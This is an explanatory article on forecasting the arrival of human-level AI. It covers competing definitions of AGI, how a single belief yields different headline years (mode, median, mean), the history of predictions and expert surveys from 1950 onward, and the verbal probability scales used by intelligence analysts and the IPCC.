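# Predicting when human-level AI will arrive, and putting numbers on the prediction

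## What a prediction of AI's arrival has to specify

A timeline forecast is a prediction of when artificial intelligence will reach a defined level of ability, ideally with probabilities attached. Researchers have made such forecasts since about 1950, and company leaders, professional forecasters and online communities now make them too. These forecasts are most often about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most cognitive work.

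Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster predicts "AGI by 2040." Nobody could judge this prediction right or wrong without more detail. The forecaster hasn't specified what would count as AGI, or whether the prediction still stands if a war or a law stops the research. The forecaster also hasn't given a probability, so readers can't tell whether the prediction means a 50% chance or near-certainty. If the prediction is repeated without its date, readers also won't know how long a wait the forecaster had in mind or what evidence the forecaster had seen.

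### The event

People disagree about how capable an AI must be to count as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. It also describes a 2023 dispute over a research team's report of "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. The two sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether that was general intelligence.

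Two working definitions of human-level AI differ widely in what they require. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson required programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, required less in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*: an AI that matches most experts at most of the intellectual work people do on a computer. That leaves out the physical world, dealing with people and, as Mollick says, most actual jobs. In November 2026 Mollick judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" there. Two months earlier Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said "I do think we're there". By Huang's usage, the forecast of AGI by 2040 was already true when it was made. Neither Huang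 nor Brockman named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed, and no generally accepted test exists.

Survey designers have tried to avoid this dispute by coining their own term. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is, and Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have defined "most" more precisely. The research group AI Impacts kept the name but made the definition stricter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the group's surveys, in which HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every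 task better and more cheaply than human workers". The surveys also include a question on the full automation of labour (FAOL), which is about occupations instead of tasks.

Superintelligence is a higher threshold on a similar scale. Bostrom defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

"Singularity" is harder to place because it does not name one threshold. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings, including three main groups. Some writers, such as Ray Kurzweil, mean accelerating technological change. Others follow Vernor Vinge and mean a horizon past which nobody can predict. A third group means an intelligence explosion, I. J. Good's idea that machines able to design better machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. A rarer meaning is the moment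 when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most people understand by the word. Writers also disagree about whether the singularity is a moment or a period. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge describes "a point where our old models must be discarded", whereas Kurzweil's 2005 definition, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, describes "a future period". Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, but nobody could check that date without first settling which meaning applies. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site, people who work on AI alignment no longer use the term much.

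A prediction also has to specify whether its date is for the first human-level system or for that system's wider effects. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, separate three events: the first system with the capability, its deployment in ordinary products and workflows, and measurable effects on society. The gaps between them can be long. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, though software spreads faster. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. AI Impacts tells its survey respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

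The terms are still useful. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can plan for the stretch inside the cloud, even though none of them will be able to name the step on which they entered it. The concept works poorly once AGI is close, and Ord thinks it is "already getting a bit misty". A disagreement over definitions that shifts the date by two years matters little to a forecast of 2060, but it can decide whether a forecast of 2028 comes true.

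### The date of the forecast and its conditions

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, which means 2030 to 2035. By May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030, or possibly sooner, and in October 2026 he estimated two to three years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports all three estimates, but its headline gives only the early end of the last range. Because his estimate changed this much within a year, "Hassabis expects AGI in about five years" means little without the month of the estimate.

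It is easier to leave out a prediction's conditions than its date. Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Grace and colleagues attach the same assumption to their HLMI question but not to their FAOL question. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it had never made clear whether its dates were for what will happen or for what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Its supplementary materials implied the first, while some of its forecasters assumed the second. Its forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who wants a date for the actual world also has to estimate how likely that assumption is to hold.

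### The forms a forecast can take

Suppose the forecaster has now settled on a definition and assumes no conditions. What remains is the probability. Behind "2040" there is a whole spread of belief, and it helps to write one down. Let the wait from the end of 2026 follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the wait follows the familiar bell curve. Let the middle value be 14 years and the spread, sigma, be 1. The probability that AGI has arrived within $t$ years is then

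$$P(T \le t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(t/14)}{1}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative function of the standard bell curve. A sigma of 1 means that one standard deviation multiplies or divides the wait by about 2.7, so roughly two-thirds of the probability lies between 5 and 38 years. The shape suits the subject: no wait can be shorter than zero, and some could be very long.

The simplest way to report this belief is as a single year, "2040". A range is more informative if it comes with a probability. This forecaster's 80% interval is 2030 to 2076, with a 10% chance of an earlier arrival and a 10% chance of a later one. Public statements often leave out the numerical probability. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called 2026–2027 "most likely" for AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things. A month later he said a similar milestone would come "almost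 certainly no later than 2030".

A forecaster can also fix a year and give the probability, which in the example is 37% by 2036 and 64% by 2046. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland quotes a forecast of this kind for transformative AI: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Or the forecaster can fix the probabilities and give the years, as Müller and Bostrom's respondents did for 10%, 50% and 90%. These years are percentiles, and in the example they are 2030, 2040 and 2076. Fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions both give points on the cumulative curve, which shows for every year the probability that the event has happened by then. The curve is the fullest form of forecast, since every other form can be derived from it. Few people draw one unaided. Grace and colleagues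 collected three pairs of year and probability from each respondent and fitted a smooth curve through them, and Adamczewski notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that the survey's results on timing usually appear in that form.

### Five headlines from one belief

A forecaster could report any of three years as the forecast. The median year is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The modal year is the most likely year, where the cumulative curve climbs most steeply. The mean year is the average of all possible arrival years, weighted by probability. The three coincide if the forecaster's distribution is symmetrical, but for the lognormal forecaster they are nearly two decades apart, and the 10% and 90% years lie even further out.

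| What the forecaster reports | Wait in years | Year | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% year | $14e^{-1.28} = 3.9$ | 2030 | 10% |
| Modal year | $14e^{-1} = 5.2$ | 2031 | 16% |
| Median year | $14$ | 2040 | 50% |
| Mean year | $14e^{1/2} = 23.1$ | 2049 | 69% |
| 90% year | $14e^{1.28} = 50.4$ | 2076 | 90% |

(The years come from rounding each wait to a whole number and adding it to 2026.)

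"AI could be here by 2030" and "AGI not expected until 2049" would both be fair headlines about this person's forecast, since the first uses the mode and the second the mean. The two years are far apart because the distribution has a long right tail. The median depends only on how much probability lies on either side of it, so moving the last tenth of the probability from the 2090s to the 2900s would leave the median at 2040, but it would make the mean decades later. The mode is where the probability is densest, so the tail doesn't affect it. With a sigma of one half, the tail is shorter, and the mode and mean move closer together, to 2037 and 2042.

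The same arithmetic applies to a group of forecasters. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of arriving. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose years from 2012 to 5000, so outliers could only be late, and they raised the mean.

People discussing AGI timelines casually seldom specify which statistic they mean. The LessWrong post *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* says its author first assumed that people meant the mean, then guessed that most of them mean the median. A reader replied that they usually think in modes, which makes their timelines sound shorter. Some published comparisons use other points in the distribution. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares groups of experts by the year by which they give AGI a 25% chance of arriving, which for the lognormal forecaster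 would be 2033.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has a lopsided forecast of this kind for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord reports that its mode is 2028, though Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord objects to summarizing this as "four years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five. When the AI Futures Project published new forecasts at the end of 2025, several newspapers mistakenly compared its new medians with its old modal year and reported a large delay. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but only from 2028 to the end of 2030.

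A median can also move later just because time passes without AGI. Suppose the lognormal forecaster reaches the end of 2030 having learned only that AGI has not arrived. They remove the probability assigned to dates before then and scale up the rest to total 100%, which moves the median to 2042. This is another reason to report a forecast with the date it was made.

### Allowing for "never"

The curve so far rises to 100%, which assumes that AGI will eventually arrive. It might not, because a catastrophe could come first or governments could permanently ban the work. A forecaster who gives "never" a 20% chance should multiply every point on the curve by 0.8, so that it levels off at 80%. This barely changes the 10% year, but it moves the median from 2040 to 2045 and leaves no 90% year, because the curve never gets that high. Any chance of "never" also makes the average wait infinite, or undefined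 if "never" isn't treated as a number. People instead quote a conditional mean, the average over only those futures in which AGI arrives. Here the conditional mean is still 2049, which leaves out the 20% chance of "never".

If a forecaster assigns 60% to "never", the curve levels off at 40% and there is no median year. The forecaster can still say "10% by 2033". They can also say "if it ever comes, my median is 2040", which is accurate but leaves out the 60% they assign to "never". A forecast such as "two-thirds by 2100" is ambiguous because the remaining third could include both later arrival and no arrival at all.

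Müller and Bostrom let respondents tick a box marked "never" instead of choosing a year. Two people ticked it for the 10% question, seven for the 50% question, and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% question. We should expect this rise, because anyone with more than a 10% doubt that HLMI will ever exist has no 90% year to give. The question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, so their doubts must have rested mostly on something other than catastrophe. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages. Counting them as later than any year would have moved the 90% median of 2075 later or left it unchanged.

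In an earlier poll, at the AI@50 conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, 123 people answered a question about when machines would, at the earliest, simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% chose "never", far too large a share to set aside, and another 41% chose "more than 50 years". Those answers have no mean, and their median, "more than 50 years", does not specify a year.

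## From single dates to three percentiles, 1950 to 2014

Most early predictions of machine intelligence give an event and a date but no probability. Alan Turing (1950) described an imitation game in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in "about fifty years' time" programmers would be able to make a computer with about a billion bits of storage play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. The 70% is the pass mark of the test. Turing gave no probability that a computer would reach it by that date, and wrote only "I believe".

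Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave shorter timelines. He predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1960 that machines would be able "within twenty years" to do "any work that a man can do". People often quote the 1960 sentence, sometimes from a 1965 book, as a failed forecast of human-level AI. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original texts in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same 1960 passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving others face to face. He was forecasting what would be technically feasible, and expected who did the work to change much less.

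Marvin Minsky, another founder, made vaguer predictions in print than his reputation suggests. In 1961 he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. His notorious prediction of a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years" comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found good reasons to distrust the article, which also got Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Minsky later recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, who had organised the field's founding workshop in 1956, that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. In 1972 McCarthy gave a range of five to five hundred years, because some of the necessary discoveries had yet to be made.

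I. J. Good, the mathematician behind the idea of an intelligence explosion, came closest to a modern forecast. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if it came within the next hundred years at all, which Good thought "odds on". That gives a range of 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989, with a longer tail on the late side, as in the lognormal example. Good also separated whether the machine would come within a century (a better than even chance) from when it would come if it did, but didn't say how much probability the range was supposed to hold.

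In 1959, Good's central estimate was that the machine was 20 years away. In 1962, Good guessed 1978, which was 16 years away. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) held that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would do so within the twentieth century. By 1970, Good's estimate was about 1994, 24 years away, give or take ten years.

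Later writers liked to quote these optimists. According to Muehlhauser, the vast majority of early AI publications contained no forecast of human-level AI, and researchers who doubted that progress would be fast may have had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever came. Remarks like this are easy to leave out of a list of predictions because they don't include a year.

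By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had learned to be careful, and published dates became rare. A search that Muehlhauser cites found only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. For all three, they extended the trend in computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* put that point at about 2010 for a $10 million supercomputer and about 2030 for a $1,000 personal computer.

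Two later forecasts made the singularity famous. In a 1993 essay, Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and added that a date before 2005 or after 2030 would surprise him. This is a range with a verbal probability, and readers have to guess how unlikely he thought a date outside it was. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil gave dates of 2029 for a computer that passes the Turing test, on which he had a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, and 2045 for the singularity. He gave no percentage for either date. AI Impacts describes the 2045 date as largely an extrapolation from hardware combined with a guess.

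### Michie's poll of 1972

The earliest known survey on the question gives a different picture of the early decades. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported in 1973 on a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it isn't clear whether Michie ran the poll. The respondents estimated how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence "at adult human level", and they seem to have had five options: 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years. By Muehlhauser's account 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 50 and 42% chose more than 50. (Müller and Bostrom reprint the results as 0%, 1%, 17%, 19% and 25%. Those add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people.)

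The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that almost all later surveys had shorter medians, mostly 30 to 40 years. The poll also had about ten times as many respondents as there are well-known predictions from the period, so it is better evidence of what researchers thought than Simon's and Minsky's predictions are. But respondents had no option between 20 and 50 years, so if many people who expected AI in, say, 35 years rounded up, the true median was well below 50.

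The poll also did not ask respondents how sure they were. Someone who chose "50 years" may have meant that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2022, or that it was nearly certain to. McCarthy's range of five to five hundred years, given the same year as the poll, has its midpoint at exactly 50 on a logarithmic scale. He could have chosen the same answer as a colleague who was confident of 2022, and the results would not have shown the difference.

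### Do the dates contain any information?

By 2012 there were enough predictions to study as a group. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave timelines. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled it by searching the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

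To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each to a single year for human-level AI. If a predictor gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they gave a year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of human-level AI, he used that year. He counted each survey as one prediction, using the median expert's answer. If someone had given a date only for partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. Some entries required judgment, since "within thirty years" could mean a range with a midpoint of fifteen years or an end date thirty years away. He also labelled each predictor as an expert or a non-expert.

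Gaps of fifty years between the experts' dates were common. Predictions most often put AI about a generation away, with 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%) placing it 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala considered this cluster only weak evidence that experts favour that distance. They were more troubled that the two groups' predictions looked almost identical when plotted, which suggested that experts and journalists were guessing in much the same way. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI had a similar spread.

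One popular explanation is that twenty years is convenient because it is near enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too far away for anyone to refute the prediction during the predictor's career. Another is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. The *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly named this the "Maes-Garreau law" in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions by comparing each predicted date with an estimate of when the predictor would die. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so they rejected the law.

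Armstrong and Sotala hadn't expected experts to do well. Psychologists who study expertise find that judgment improves with repeated tasks and quick feedback, and people who predict when human-level AI will arrive get neither. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind, which takes predictable amounts of work and money, from insight, which is unpredictable. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem then open for more than 150 years, for which nobody could sensibly have predicted a date. Predicting a date for AI from faster computers treats the whole problem as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala complained that people who do this often don't show that no new insight is needed.

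### The reanalysis

AI Impacts later cleaned the database and re-examined some of the same questions. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes removing duplicates, survey results, repeat predictions by one person within ten years and entries collected in a biased way. AI Impacts also added some missing predictions, bringing the total to 65. It replaced Armstrong's single year with two: the latest year in which a statement implies that AI is less likely than not, and the earliest in which it implies that AI is more likely than not. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the first year, while "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives both. The medians were 2033 and 2037 respectively, compared with 2030 by Armstrong's method.

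The result on lifetimes held up. Older predictors would give shorter waits if people expected AI just before their deaths, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero. The pioneers' reputation for predicting short waits also held up, for those who published dates. All six predictions from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the dataset's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of being shorter, the chance of all six being shorter would be $(1/2)^6$, or 1.6%.

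In *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, however, AI Impacts rejected the argument from failed predictions because short predictions fail first. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, three people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years respectively. If there is still no AI by the end of 2010, three 10-year predictions, two 20-year predictions and one 30-year prediction have failed. Half of the failures are 10-year predictions, compared with a third of all predictions. If people's prediction habits never changed, the failures should therefore look shorter than the whole set. Armstrong and Sotala found that the two looked the same, which implies that the newer predictions differ from the old ones, the opposite of what they concluded. AI Impacts didn't think this made the newer predictions more credible, because it directly compared predictions made before and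 after 2000 and found them much alike.

Predicting "twenty years" decade after decade looks like proof that the predictors are ignoring the evidence. It need not be. AI Impacts notes that some reasonable probability distributions look the same after time has passed, and the exponential distribution is the simplest. Suppose a forecaster in 1960 thinks that AI has the same small chance of arriving in every year in which it hasn't arrived yet. With a rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance of waiting more than $t$ further years, given that $s$ years have already gone by, is

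$$P(T > s+t \mid T > s) = \frac{e^{-\lambda (s+t)}}{e^{-\lambda s}} = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The $s$ has dropped out, so the years already spent waiting make no difference. If the chance is about 3.4% a year, the median wait is 20 years in 1960, 1980 and 2000 alike. A forecaster who gave that answer each time would have been consistent, but this doesn't show that it was sensible to learn nothing about AI in forty years except that it hadn't arrived.

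A bigger weakness of the database is its selection of people. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three sources: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews. People who researched "artificial general intelligence" under that name also gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. For predictions since 2000, AI Impacts puts the median at 2033 for the first group and 2051 for the second. Surveys also tend to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, as one would expect if people with the most exciting views are the keenest to publish them.

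### Asking for 10%, 50% and 90%

Around 2009, surveys began to ask for probabilities. Earlier ones asked only when something would happen. In 2005, for instance, 26 technology experts gave a median of 2085 for machines functionally equivalent to the human brain. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) notes that it is unclear how people interpret such a question. They may give the year by which they think the event is 50% likely, or something else. Surveys can remove this ambiguity by stating the percentages they want dates for.

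Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for researchers who wanted to build general intelligence directly. They asked about several milestones separately, and even within this small group the forecasts depended on the milestone. The median year for a 50% chance was 2030 for passing a nine-year-old's school exams, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel prize. They also asked for forecasts with and without extra funding, an early use of conditional forecasts.

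In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom asked people at the Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford a broader question. Assuming no global catastrophe halted progress, by what year did they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence? They could also answer "never". The 35 people who replied, 41% of those asked, gave medians of 2028, 2050 and 2150. Many belonged to the same circle as the AGI-09 group, but their median 50% year was a decade later than that group's.

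Starting in 2011, the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts individually, using almost the same wording. They included the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Kruel usually told them to assume favourable political and economic development, and asked about AI "roughly as good as humans (or better, perhaps unevenly)" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. An AI could meet that description and still be unable to do most jobs. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) reports that twenty people gave all three years, with medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070.

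Those medians combine two very different groups. When AI Impacts separated Kruel's interviewees by field, the median was 2031 for the AGI researchers and 2062 for the other AI researchers. The combined figure therefore depends heavily on how many of each Kruel interviewed. AGI researchers may know more because they work on the most relevant problem. But optimists are also the most likely to choose such work, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

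### Multiplying the steps

Percentiles still leave the forecaster to produce each number by intuition. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested in 2011 splitting the question up first. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, took Vinge's scenario as three events. $A$ is that people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years. $B$ is that those computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people. $C$ is that this transforms the world beyond recognition. Since $C$ requires $B$ and $B$ requires $A$,

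$$p(C) = p(C \mid B)\; p(B \mid A)\; p(A).$$

Nielsen looked for the range of probabilities a reasonable person could hold, rather than arguing for particular values, and excluded values that seemed overconfident. To justify putting $p(A)$ at 1%, someone would need a deep insight into how human thought differs from computing, and Nielsen thought nobody had one. Putting it at 99% would mean ruling out every unknown obstacle, including the collapse of civilization. Nielsen therefore allowed 0.1 to 0.9 for $p(A)$ and $p(B \mid A)$, and 0.2 to 0.9 for $p(C \mid B)$.

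| | $p(A)$ | $p(B \mid A)$ | $p(C \mid B)$ | $p(C)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm sceptic | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Moderate sceptic | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| Moderate enthusiast | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% |
| Firm enthusiast | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

Nielsen concluded that a moderate person should put the probability of the singularity between 1% and 50%, and that anyone who dismisses it outright should therefore give a careful argument. People at the outer limits would be rather unusual, since a firm sceptic has to be as doubtful as reason allows about all three steps at once.

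A commenter on the essay objected that the answer depends on how many steps one counts. If the last step is divided in two and each half is given the same 0.2 to 0.9, the range for that step widens from 20–90% to 4–81%. With more divisions, the bottom of the range falls towards zero and the top falls too. Nielsen had answered that adding a step changes nothing, because the equation is an identity. That is true of a person's actual probabilities, which must multiply to the same total however they are divided, but not when every uncertain step is given the same standard range. The objection is a good one, and it means that Nielsen's range comes partly from the choice of three steps. The decomposition is more useful for finding out which step two people disagree about than for producing a range.

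### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 to get past small, like-minded samples. They invited about 550 people from four groups: participants at the 2011 conference "Philosophy and Theory of AI" in Thessaloniki (PT-AI), who were mostly theorists and often critical of large claims about AI; participants at two AGI conferences in Oxford in 2012; members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN); and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI (TOP100). The questionnaire avoided the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", which might have associated it with a particular camp.

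The main question was by what year respondents would "see a (10% / 50% / 90%) probability for such HLMI to exist", and they could answer "never" instead of giving a year. The table shows the medians alongside those of the three smaller studies.

| Group | Answers | Response rate | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 (Turing test) | 21 | unknown | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
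| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 | 41% | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel's interviews | 20 | unknown | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| PT-AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom, combined | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The combined 50% year of 2040 became the best-known result, but only the AGI group, which supplied 72 of the 170 answers, gave that year. The other three groups gave 2048 or 2050, so weighting the groups equally would have made the combined year several years later. The combined mean for the 50% year was 2081. Respondents agreed fairly well on when HLMI might start to be possible but hardly at all on when it would be nearly certain. Across the whole table, the 10% years lie within eight years of one another and the 50% years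 within fifteen, while the 90% years span 85.

Some people may not have responded because they found the question foolish. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research since the 1960s and was a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To check whether such refusals had skewed the results, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them to answer, and three did. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from PT-AI expected it later. These answers don't suggest that non-respondents would have chosen later dates, but three are too few to rule it out.

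Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom had respondents choose research approaches from a list, partly to make them think about what HLMI would involve. Nearly 18% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Taken literally, those people should have answered "never" to all three percentages, but only two respondents in the entire survey ticked "never" for 10%, so many of them must have given a date anyway.

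Müller and Bostrom then asked about superintelligence, this time fixing the years and asking for probabilities. Assuming that HLMI exists at some point, respondents estimated how likely it was that machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would follow within 2 years and within 30. The median answers were 10% and 75%. The AGI group gave the highest estimates, at 15% and 90%, and TOP100 the lowest, at 5% and 50%.

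The 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years applies only once HLMI exists, and the chance of HLMI by 2040 is 50%, so the two figures don't imply a 75% chance of superintelligence by 2070. For a single forecaster who held both median views, Nielsen's multiplication gives $0.5 \times 0.75$, or 37.5%, for HLMI by 2040 followed by superintelligence within 30 years. The full probability of superintelligence by 2070 is somewhat higher, because HLMI could also arrive after 2040 and lead to superintelligence more quickly.

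Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to gauge what experts thought, and that readers shouldn't take the results as well-founded predictions. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the medians left too little probability for late arrival. Even if science continued undisturbed, a 10% chance that HLMI would still not exist by 2075, or even by 2100, seemed too low to him. The 28 respondents who answered "never" to the 90% question presumably also thought the chance was higher than 10%.

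## Fixed scales of probability words, bins and years

Müller and Bostrom fixed three percentages and let respondents name almost any year. Other organisers have restricted the answers further, to a short list of words, a set of ranges or a list of years. They do this so that everyone means the same thing by an answer and they can tally the answers.

### Words tied to numbers

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved it, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked the other board members, their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. People who agree that "AGI is a serious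 possibility by 2030" could likewise have very different odds in mind.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to assign numbers to probability words. They first gave each of eleven phrases its own odds, but soon gave this up because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not have inferred them from the words. They then started from the numbers and defined five steps between impossibility and certainty. David Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. Kent's scale never became compulsory. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought it gave ordinary language a bogus precision.

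The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, now gives them an official seven-step scale in its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as ICD 203. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines a different scale, also with seven terms, for climate scientists writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The table converts Kent's central values and margins ("75%, give or take about 12%") into ranges.

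| Kent, 1964 | US intelligence (ICD 203) | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
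| | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

"Likely" means 55–80% in ICD 203, the standard for American intelligence analysts, and 66–100% on the IPCC scale used by climate scientists. A 60% chance is therefore "likely" on the first scale and "about as likely as not" on the second. For the lognormal forecaster from earlier, whose median for AGI is 2040, the first year by which AGI is "likely" is 2042 under ICD 203, when the curve reaches 55%, and 2047 under the IPCC scale. Two newspapers could report "AGI likely by 2042" and "AGI likely by 2047" from the same forecast.

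The scales also differ in whether their ranges overlap or leave gaps. ICD 203 divides probabilities into adjacent bands, so almost every probability has one correct word. The IPCC's bands overlap, and a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". This is harmless in a report whose writers choose the most informative word, but it would be a problem in a survey, because two people who both believed 95% could choose different answers. Kent's bands leave gaps, so a forecast of 18% has no word. Kent's essay also uses "unlikely" inconsistently, as a synonym for "probably not" (about 30%) in one place and to mean about one chance in four in another.

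Definitions can also change within an organisation. IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment* set the upper limit of "likely" at 90%. The panel's next assessment raised it to 100%, and IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* for the sixth assessment kept that range. Anyone comparing the word across reports has to know which assessment each use came from.

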